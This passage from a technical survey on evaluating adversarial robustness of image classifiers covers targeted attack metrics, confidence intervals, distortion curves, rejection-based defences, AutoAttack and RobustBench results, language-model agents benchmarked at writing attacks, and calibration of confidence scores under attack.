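An evaluator can also combine results over targets. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, define several measures for an attacker who tries each wrong answer in turn. They tested models that read text and pick from a fixed list of answers, so their results don't apply to image classifiers, but the definitions carry over:

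- **Targeted success rate:** of all pairs of an initially correct input and a wrong answer, the share in which the attacker gets that answer.
- **Full control:** the share of initially correct inputs on which the attacker can force every wrong answer, using a separate attack for each.
- **Accuracy under attack:** the share of all inputs that the model answers correctly and on which the attacker can't force any wrong answer.

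With ten classes, the 900 images in the example require 8,100 attacks. If 540 of them reach their target, the targeted success rate is again 6.7%, but the other two measures depend on how the successes are distributed.

| Measure | One target on each of 540 images | All nine targets on each of 60 images |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Full control | 0% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy under attack | 36% | 84% |

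In the first case, the attacker can make the classifier mislabel most images but can't freely choose the label for any of them. In the second, most images are safe, but the attacker can make the classifier assign any label to the rest. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart by running an attack with one random target per image.

Birur and colleagues also report the average share of wrong answers that the attacker can force on each input. This average differs from the targeted success rate only when inputs have different numbers of possible answers, so the two are the same on CIFAR-10.

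Birur and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces the answer the attacker aimed for. This definition needs changing for images. For a classifier that is claimed to stay correct, accuracy under attack should count an image as broken if an attack produces any wrong label. For example, if an attack aimed at "dog" makes the classifier label a cat picture "ship", that picture should count as broken even if the separate attack aimed at "ship" failed.

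Carlini and Wagner measured full control on image classifiers in 2016, calling it the "worst case", in which the attacker must reach the hardest target. Birur and colleagues say prior work had not measured full control, which may be true of the models they tested. Carlini and Wagner tried the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10 with no fixed limit on the perturbation. It succeeded on 99% of images with the easiest target, 51% with a random one and 1% with the hardest, so the attacker had full control of about 1% of the images.

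Full control is also harder to achieve with more classes. An attacker may be able to reach hundreds of classes on every ImageNet image and still have a low rate of full control.

### How much the choice of images matters

A different sample of 1,000 images would have given a slightly different result. For a share p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 images, the margin of error is 2.7 percentage points, so the accuracy on all images of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 72.3% to 77.7%. The targeted success rate of 6.7% on 900 images has a margin of 1.6 points. With 10,000 images, the margin on 75% shrinks to 0.8 points. Many of the compute-intensive attacks on diffusion purifiers are tested on far fewer images. In the re-test of DiffPure on 256 images, the accuracy under each attack has a margin of about six points.

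If the attack never succeeds, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. Birur and colleagues instead use the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 0.4% if none of 900 attacks succeeds.

Two defences tested on the same images need a different calculation. Suppose one keeps 75% accuracy and the other 73%. Their separate margins overlap, which seems to make the difference meaningless, but many images are easy or hard for both defences and tell the evaluator nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the defences disagree. If b images survive only with the first defence and c only with the second, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when

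(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

With b = 30 and c = 10 the result is 10, so the first defence is very probably better against this attack. With b = 110 and c = 90 the result is 2, and the same gap of two points could easily be chance. The test requires the outcome for each image, which is another reason to publish per-image outcomes.

These margins account only for the choice of images, not for the possibility that the attack was too weak, like the attacks with few iterations that made adversarial logit pairing look robust.

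### Smallest distortions and the curve

All the rates so far depend on one perturbation budget. An evaluator can instead look for the smallest perturbation that works on each image:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which C(x + δ) ≠ y

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t. In the untargeted case, an image that the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero. The median of these distances is the median smallest distortion. The distances also give accuracy at every budget at once:

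accuracy at ε = #{d(x) > ε} / N

Suppose ten images have smallest distances of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Accuracy is 90% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255. The median distance is 6/255. Plotting accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy, passes 50% around the median and should eventually reach zero.

No attack is certain to find the true smallest distance, so Scionis and colleagues run many attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. This applies the per-image worst case to the whole curve. These distances can be too large but never too small, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget.

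Carlini and Wagner's attack provides these distances directly, but with PGD the evaluator has to rerun the attack on each image at different budgets, usually chosen by binary search.

Results from Dong and colleagues show why one point on the curve isn't enough. They attacked several CIFAR-10 defences with the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same as PGD without a random start. Among these defences, Convex is a certified training method, and RSE averages predictions over random noise inside the network.

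| Defence | Clean accuracy | Median smallest distortion | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 (about 4/255) | 34.3% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 (about 5/255) | 23.5% |

RSE is better by the median, but Convex is better at 8/255. The two curves must cross between the medians and 8/255, so a developer could make either defence look better by choosing the budget. This crossing matters because it falls within the range of budgets that people use. Dong and colleagues also found that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, does better than the standard version at a budget of 0.05 but worse at 0.15. That reversal matters less in practice because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget. Scionis and colleagues also found crossings among newer defences, and they rank defences by the area under the curve.

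When an attack sometimes fails, Carlini and Wagner average the smallest distance only over its successes. This leaves out the hardest images, so a weak attack that breaks only the easiest ones can appear to need less distortion than a strong attack that breaks them all. A median over all images avoids this if the evaluator treats each failure as an infinite distance and the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. For attacks with no limit on the perturbation, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate, which should always be 100%.

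Choosing a target usually makes the smallest perturbation larger, but researchers disagree about how much. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several sizes and found that choosing a target adds only a modest amount of l2 distortion, which falls as images get larger. Carlini and Wagner's older results look less favourable to the attacker. On CIFAR-10, a random target needed an average l2 distance of 0.33, compared with 0.17 for the easiest target. On ImageNet it needed 0.96, compared with 0.32 without a target, so the ratio rose from about two to three. But ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, so a random target there is usually less similar to the true class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues test the effect of image size better because they keep the subject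 matter the same. They also separate the average distortion over all pairs of true and target classes from the distortion for the hardest pair, since a few pairs can need much more than the average.

Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. By this measure, a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps is more resistant than one that falls to zero after ten. The curve is useful for a system that limits how many queries an attacker can make, but it has little value for white-box attacks because, as Carlini and colleagues note, hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

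### Defences that reject images

A classifier that can reject an image has a fourth possible outcome, and the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the stricter of the common definitions. The defended classifier must accept the clean image and label it correctly, and it must either reject or correctly label each perturbed version within the budget. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a classifier that rejects everything scores zero.

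Suppose the developers in the earlier example add a detector. It wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 clean images that the classifier gets right. The evaluator attacks the remaining 855 with a method that accounts for the detector. The detector rejects 240 of the attacked images. The classifier assigns 500 of the rest to their true class, 40 to the target class and 75 to other classes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
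|---|---|---|
| Clean images correct and accepted | 855 / 1,000 | 85.5% |
| Attacked images correct and accepted | 500 / 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Attacked images correct or rejected | 740 / 1,000 | 74.0% |
| Accuracy on accepted attacked images | 500 / 615 | 81.3% |
| Targeted success rate | 40 / 855 | 4.7% |

The 74.0% is Tramèr's measure, estimated with a single attack. The 81.3% is the accuracy figure most favorable to the defense, and it would rise if the detector rejected more of the difficult images. *GAT* (2019) notes that error is no longer 100% minus accuracy once a classifier can reject images. Here, the classifier is correct on 50.0% of the test images under attack, but the attack produces an accepted wrong label on 11.5%.

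Any of these figures should be reported with the rejection rate on clean images. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) sets the rejection threshold so that the system rejects at most 10% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. It also reports accuracy with and without rejection, which shows how much of the result comes from the detector.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network to check the first network's label, and they attack both together. The share of attacks the checker catches depends strongly on its rejection threshold. On CIFAR-10, under PGD at 8/255, it caught 38.8% of successful targeted attacks when allowed to reject 5% of clean images, and 21.5% when allowed to reject only 1%. With the thresholds they chose for actual use, which rejected 5.55% of clean images, 57.2% of the attacks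 got through. A different attack, with an l2 limit of 3.0, got through 95.6% of the time.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used an unusual denominator. They collected 1,000 attacked images, 100 for each class, that the first network had already assigned to the target class, and counted how many got past the checker. The 57.2% is therefore a share of successful attacks on the first network, not of all attempts. If only half of the attempts had fooled that network, the attacker would have beaten the whole system on 28.6% of all attempts. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) avoids this problem with a joint success rate, the share of initially correctly classified images that the classifier mislabels after the attack and the detector misses. For a targeted claim, the evaluator would count only those assigned to the target class.

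Counting a rejected adversarial image as a success may hide a weakness, because an attacker might only want the system to reject images. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a defence called CCAT on handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and scored 75.50% by Tramèr's measure, but it could be made to reject 99.30% of the test images with perturbations of at most 0.02. An attacker could therefore stop the system from working with almost invisible changes.

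Chen and colleagues therefore penalize such rejections in a curve plotted against α, a fraction between 0 and 1. The classifier must predict the true class for perturbations up to α times the budget, but for larger ones it may either predict the true class or reject the input. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy, with every rejection counted as an error. For CCAT, the curve starts at 75.50% and falls to at most 0.7% at α = 0.05, which corresponds to the perturbation of 0.02.

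Tramèr also offers a way to judge whether a score with rejection is believable. Suppose a system withstands every attack up to a distance ε on some image, by labelling correctly or rejecting. Anyone could in principle use it to build a classifier that never rejects and withstands attacks up to ε/2 on that image:

1. Run the system on the perturbed image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

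The search always finds an image that the system accepts, because the clean image is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the input. Any image it finds is within ε of the clean image, so its label must be correct. The search would take far too long to run, but the argument still means that 74% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 is as strong a claim as 74% without rejection at 4/255.

When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so a detector claiming 90% at 8/255 deserved suspicion. He applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Later attacks completely broke many of these defences.

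## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and automated attackers

Most developers test their networks with a standard suite, which is a fixed set of attacks with fixed settings, instead of designing a new attack for each network. They then compare the resulting robust accuracy with other networks' scores on a public leaderboard. Using the same suite makes results comparable and stops developers from choosing a weak attack. Developers usually use the AutoAttack suite and the RobustBench leaderboard.

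### AutoAttack's four parts

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. The user chooses a distance measure and a budget, and the standard version then runs four attacks in sequence.

| Part | Search | Method |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | Untargeted | PGD that sets its own step size |
| APGD, DLR loss | Targeted, nine classes | The same search with a loss based on logits |
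| FAB | Targeted, nine classes | Looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | Tries random square patches, without gradients |

APGD (auto-projected gradient descent) starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far, so a badly chosen step size can't ruin the test.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss protects against another common fault. Its untargeted form is

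DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture with logits of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, which is roughly what defensive distillation does, leaves the result at −0.5, so the gradient doesn't vanish as it does with softmax. The targeted form replaces the best wrong logit with the target's and uses a slightly different denominator.

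The nine targets are the wrong classes that the network ranks highest on the clean image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. AutoAttack uses them to find any error, so it counts the image as broken even if the run towards "ship" ends at "dog". An untargeted search tends to follow whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and the attack fails if that direction doesn't lead to an error. Using nine targets lets the search try nine different directions. For FAB, targets also save computation, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step.

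AutoAttack stops testing an image as soon as one attack breaks it, so the final score is a per-image worst case and robust networks take longer to test. Scionis and colleagues found that it used an average of 195 forward and backward passes per image on a network whose accuracy fell to 0.0%, and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1%.

According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein used the suite to re-test more than 50 defended models when it first appeared. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

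### RobustBench and its leaders

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack, its architecture, its publication venue and year, and whether it used extra training data. In *Initial Query*, Carlini gave a language model an older copy of the table as a data-extraction task. That copy has two more columns, one for the best known robust accuracy, in case another attack has done better than AutoAttack, and one that marks models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

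*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in mid-2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, l2 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, l-infinity | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, l-infinity | 78.80% | 62.12% |

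All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small variations in its internal features. The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017, especially since AutoAttack is a stronger test than theirs. The ImageNet result allows perturbations only half as large, so the two datasets' scores aren't directly comparable.

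The newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better defences may exist that nobody has submitted.

Robust classifiers are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, 5.9 and 12.2 points above the leading robust models. The ImageNet comparison is a little unfair, because the 91.0% belongs to CoCa, a model trained on billions of images from the web, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average gap was 8.5 points, which is probably closer to the accuracy lost to the defence itself.

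RobustBench also normally excludes randomised models, models whose gradients are generally zero, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because AutoAttack's standard version can badly overestimate their robustness. The leaderboard therefore consists mostly of adversarially trained networks and is little help in comparing them with diffusion purifiers or detectors.

### Attack ensembles for the whole curve

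In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack measures robustness at only one perturbation budget and doesn't show how much more a better attack would find. They replace it with ensembles of smallest-perturbation attacks, which produce the whole distortion curve, and test these on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each.

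Their reference point is the *attack frontier*, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds for each image. Suppose attack A needs distances of 2, 6 and 9 (in units of 1/255) to break three images, and attack B needs 3, 4 and 9. The frontier is 2, 4 and 9. They then score each attack by how close it comes to the frontier:

optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c × ε₀ − area under the frontier's curve)

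Here c is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. In the example, c is 1, ε₀ is 9, and the area under each curve is the average distance: 5.67 for A, 5.33 for B and 5 for the frontier. Attack A scores 83% and B scores 92%. Running both and keeping the smaller distance for each image scores 100%.

A score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better. Adding a stronger attack moves the frontier and may lower every older score.

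The full pool includes seven basic attacks, with versions that target each of the nine most likely wrong classes and versions that start from five random points. Running it takes too many queries for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that need fewer. At each step, they gave more queries to whichever attack raised average optimality the most per added query, until the total reached 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They used 17 models to choose the ensembles and the other 13 to test them.

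The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 models. The l1 distance is the sum of all the changes to an image, ignoring their signs. The reference budgets are the standard ones, such as 8/255 for l-infinity on CIFAR-10.

| Distance | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the reference budget | Mean accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
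| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new ensemble improves on AutoAttack most clearly under l2. On one ImageNet model, at a perturbation budget of 3.0, it reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. The 4,000-query version was already at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the l2 reference budgets, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries.

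Under l-infinity, the most common setting, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard perturbation budget and usually needs fewer queries than the 12,000-query ensemble. The whole-curve comparison is approximate because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Some of the l-infinity differences are below a tenth of a point, too small to mean much.

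The ensembles also give some evidence on whether targets help an attack find errors, because the selection procedure could allot queries to targeted runs or to random restarts. In the 12,000-query ensembles, targeted runs received 39% of the queries under l2, 43% under l0 (which counts changed values), less than 1% under l-infinity and none under l1. None of the 4,000-query ensembles used a target. Targets therefore seem worth using only when enough queries remain after the basic attacks, and only for some distance measures. But AutoAttack, which relies heavily on targets, did slightly better at the l-infinity reference budgets, so the procedure may have allotted too few queries to targeted runs there.

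### How rankings change with the budget

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten l2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under l-infinity. Some of this movement is probably unimportant. All the models are close to their clean accuracy at very small budgets and close to zero accuracy at very large ones, so a few images out of 1,000 can change a model's rank.

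Other changes are too large to dismiss. At the standard l2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks kept 71.1% accuracy, while a network trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the second network is more accurate, and it also does slightly better over the whole curve.

Scionis and colleagues defined a *defence frontier* to rank defences without choosing a perturbation budget. For each image, the frontier uses the defence that needs the largest perturbation to break. If the smallest perturbations that break one defence on three images have sizes 2, 4 and 9, and those for another defence have sizes 5, 3 and 6, the frontier is 5, 4 and 9. A defence's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve. The first defence scores 5/6, or 83%, and the second scores 4.67/6, or 78%.

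Every defence on a given dataset and distance measure has the same denominator, so this ranks them by their average smallest distance. That average is a sensible summary, but it still involves a choice of budget, because it counts resistance to perturbations far larger than anyone's threat model allows. Under l-infinity, the top CIFAR-10 defence is a network by Gowal and colleagues, with a score of 87.7%. But at 8/255 it kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two lower-ranked networks kept 67.8%, so either of those two is a better choice for a developer whose threat model stops at 8/255.

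Ranks also depend heavily on the distance measure. Gowal's network ranks first under l-infinity but 13th under l0, 14th under l1 and 16th under l2. A network trained against l1 attacks ranks in the top three under l0, l1 and l2 but 16th under l-infinity.

The curves can save computation when a developer compares a new defence with an established one. Extra queries can only lower a curve, so Scionis and colleagues reject the new defence without further tests if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old one's after 12,000. This works as long as both defences face the same pool of attacks. The old defence's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack from outside the pool could lower it.

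### What a suite score leaves out

A high AutoAttack score doesn't measure how often an attacker can get a chosen label. The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so AutoAttack broke 19.6% of the images the model had classified correctly. If no attack could break any others, and the attacker picks a random wrong class as the target for each image, the targeted success rate is about 2.2% when every broken image has just one reachable wrong class and 19.6% when all nine are reachable. AutoAttack's results can't narrow this range because the suite stops working on an image after the first error, so claims about targeted attacks need a separate test.

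A fixed suite also can't adapt to an unusual defence. AutoAttack badly overestimated the robustness of a defence with dummy classes because it treated a dummy label as a mistake. A fixed suite can also underestimate robustness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, the lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 model, from Stutz and colleagues, kept 0.0% accuracy at the reference budgets. This model appears to be CCAT, the defence described earlier that protects itself by rejecting images. The paper's test counted only the top label, so it would have ignored any rejections. The 0.0% is a fair result for the network alone but is weak evidence about the complete defence.

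Scionis and colleagues' own ensembles contain only white-box attacks that use gradients, and they acknowledge that these ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, and its software warns users if Square Attack breaks images that the gradient-based attacks missed.

Some developers now say that the standard suite would overstate their defence's robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a robust network's last layer with one that compares each image's features with typical features for each class. Part of that comparison depends on which class the old last layer ranks first, so the output can jump abruptly and give gradient-based attacks misleading gradients. Wang therefore created adversarial images by attacking two smoother stand-ins, one of them the original network, and tested those images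 on the actual defence. Wang then ran Square Attack directly on the defence.

Under this test, the new layer raised one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The 76.4% is higher than RobustBench's leading score, but the two come from different tests and can't be ranked against each other. The 76.4% may also fall further, because the only attack in the final protocol that runs on the complete defence doesn't use gradients. RobustBench invites researchers to submit better attacks and adaptive evaluations alongside the standard scores. Researchers should likewise treat a standard suite as a minimum test that every defence should pass before they design attacks specifically for it.

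### Language models that write attacks

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so many defences are never tested against one. Language-model agents could remove that obstacle, because they can read code, run it and revise their own work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well these agents carry out such attacks.

Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. They couldn't get most of that code to run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They then added 24 simplified versions of published defences from a course on evaluating robustness.

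The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 attacked images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the attacked images is less than half its clean accuracy. This rule is easy to check, but it doesn't take into account the robust accuracy that the developers claimed. If clean accuracy is 90%, the threshold is 45%, so a defence that claimed 80% robust accuracy and fell to 50% would count as unbroken, while one that correctly claimed 40% would count as broken once an agent reduced its accuracy to that level.

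General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four stages, much as a human attacker would. The table shows the number of real implementations, out of 51, on which the agent completed each stage using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model.

| Stage | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class scores | 31 |
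| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD and break the defence | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Other failures came from gradient problems that human evaluators also face. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented one that just added up the pixels, which gave a nonzero gradient that was useless for finding adversarial images.

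The teaching versions were much easier to break. In the March 2025 version of the paper, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real ones (21%) but fewer of the teaching versions (54%). The paper is inconsistent about the 13%, which the text equates with six of 51 defences (nearer 12%), while a figure caption gives nine. With either count, success on the teaching versions did not predict success on real research code well.

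These numbers went out of date within months. In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching versions and 30% of the real implementations, while several agents combined broke 87% and 37%, respectively. There seems to be no published rerun with the much stronger models of 2026, so the 37% is best read as a low estimate of what agents can do now.

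A model may have seen published attacks on several of these defences in training. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought this had little effect, partly because the agents rarely succeeded and partly because giving them the relevant attack paper barely helped. Neither reason would apply to a rerun with a model that breaks most of the defences, so newly published defences would make a cleaner test.

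Other researchers use agents to tune known attacks. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) have language models adjust and blend three existing attacks for each image. One of these attacks shifts parts of the image instead of changing pixel values directly. They report better transfer between network architectures, which could help against a defence whose gradients are unavailable, but this is different from finding the flaw in an unfamiliar defence.

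As with any attack, an agent's success is much stronger evidence than its failure, which may only mean that the agent couldn't run the code. An attempt is still cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in early 2025, depending on the model.

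## What confidence scores show and hide

A success rate counts all failed attacks the same, whether they almost worked or made no progress. Confidence scores can show the difference, so many papers report the probabilities of the true and target classes before and after an attack. But the scores also depend on the scale of the classifier's logits and on when the attack stopped, neither of which reflects the defence's robustness.

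### Near misses

Suppose two defended classifiers give the earlier cat picture the same scores before an attack, and an attack targeting "ship" fails against both.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Classifier A, after | 48% | 6% | 46% |
| Classifier B, after | 84% | 14% | 2% |

Both still answer "cat", but A came very close to answering "ship". The margin between the two logits can be worked out from the probabilities:

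z_y − z_t = log(p_y / p_t)

The attack reduced the margin from 4 to 0.04 for A (99%) and from 4 to 3.74 for B (7%). A slightly larger budget would probably break A. B may be robust, or its gradient may be useless to the attacker, so a margin that barely moves is a reason to check the attack again.

Scores also show where the probability went. Suppose a model has only three classes, and an attack meant to turn "cat" into "ship" lowers "cat" to 40% but raises "ship" to only 5%. "Dog" then has the other 55%, so the model labels the image "dog". With 1,000 classes, it is hard to tell from the original and target scores alone whether another class has won, so evaluators should also print the highest-scoring class other than those two.

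On ImageNet, the target's rank is often more informative than its probability. An attack may lift the target from 800th place to second while raising its probability to only 3%. But rank doesn't show whether a target in second place is just behind the top class or far behind it.

For a test set, evaluators can report the share of surviving images on which the attack closed more than, say, 90% of the margin. If that share is large, a slightly larger budget will probably raise the success rate steeply.

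### The same classifier at 59.9% and 99.97%

In the four-pixel example, the true class starts at 59.9%, and the best attack at a budget of 0.05 raises the target class to 52.5%. These percentages make the classifier's confidence look low and the attack look weak. Multiplying all the logits by 20 raises both percentages, which makes the confidence look high and the attack look strong.

| | Original logits | Logits × 20 |
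|---|---|---|
| True class before the attack | 59.9% | 99.97% |
| Target class after the attack | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest successful change per pixel | just over 0.04 | just over 0.04 |

The multiplication doesn't change any predicted label, so the same perturbations succeed. A developer who wanted the attack to look weak could multiply by 0.1 instead, and the model would still predict the target class, but with only 50.2% confidence.

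Scores from two classifiers therefore can't be compared directly. It is safer to compare the share of the margin that the attack closes, because a constant factor cancels out. In the example, that share is 125% with either set of logits, since the margin goes from −0.4 to +0.1 in one and from −8 to +2 in the other. The factor doesn't cancel if a defence rescales each image's logits differently.

Rescaling the logits can also stop an attack from finding mistakes that the classifier still makes, as it did with defensive distillation. Raina, Tan and colleagues produced the same effect in text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They rescaled the logits of a film review classifier to make it extremely confident. Its clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under a word-swapping attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%. The attack uses changes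 in the scores to choose words, and scores near 100% hardly change.

Some training methods caused the same overconfidence by accident. In one case, accuracy under the same attack reached 61.1%, which a developer could easily have mistaken for a real improvement. Raina and colleagues eliminated most of these gains by rescaling the logits before attacking, and they recommend doing so in every evaluation. For image classifiers, a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, such as AutoAttack's DLR loss, serves the same purpose.

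### Calibration on clean images and under attack

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when its confidence is 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Scores from two calibrated classifiers can be compared. Developers often calibrate a classifier by dividing its logits by a constant chosen on clean images, which sets their otherwise arbitrary scale.

This calibration may not hold under attack. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean images with an average confidence of 90%. If an attack cuts its accuracy to 45% while its average confidence only falls to 80%, its scores are 35 percentage points too high on average.

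The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, measured it for 71 robust networks from RobustBench and for ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The table gives the average results on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
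|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

These numbers seem too large. Ordinary networks label about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so their average confidence can exceed their accuracy by at most about five points, not 67. The difference between the two groups is easier to believe because other measurements in the study support it. Under PGD, for example, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The robust networks were less confident overall, and their confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

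Grabinski and colleagues also warn that calibration error is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. If a classifier gets every image wrong, its calibration error equals its average confidence. With an average confidence of 20%, it would score 0.20, which looks good next to the figures in the table.

A certificate for the label doesn't cover the confidence score, which an attacker may be able to change a great deal without changing the label. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) derives separate worst-case bounds for calibration. It gives a formula for the bound on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, but only an approximate bound for the expected calibration error.

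### When the attack stops

A low score for the target class may only mean that the attack stopped early. On the four-pixel classifier, PGD reaches the target class on the third step with a score of 51.2%, which rises to 52.5% if the attack continues to the fifth step. With the logits multiplied by 20, the scores at those steps are 73.1% and 88.1%.

Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the evaluator choose κ, the lead in logits that the target class must have over every other class. With ten classes and κ = 0, a target score just above 10% can be enough for the attack to succeed. At κ = 5, the target must be at least e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as any other class, which puts its score above 94%. An evaluator could therefore get both low-confidence and high-confidence mistakes from the same defence, as long as the budget allows the larger lead. The value of κ also has to suit the scale of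 the logits, because multiplying them by 20 makes a lead of 5 much easier to reach.

A low target score is evidence about the defence only if the attack was designed to raise that score. Evaluators should run the attack for its full number of steps and keep the image with the highest target score instead of the first one that succeeds.

*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) leaves this step out. Its classifier estimates uncertainty by running several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. On one image, PGD caused a wrong label and raised the uncertainty from 0.222 to 2.454 at a budget of 0.02 and to 5.614 at 0.03. The paper concludes that the model signals unreliable predictions under attack. But standard PGD isn't designed to keep uncertainty low, and an attack that was might well have produced a wrong label with low uncertainty.

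Standard attacks can also lower a model's uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. On most of them, both accuracy and uncertainty fell, so the model was more confident on attacked images than on clean ones.

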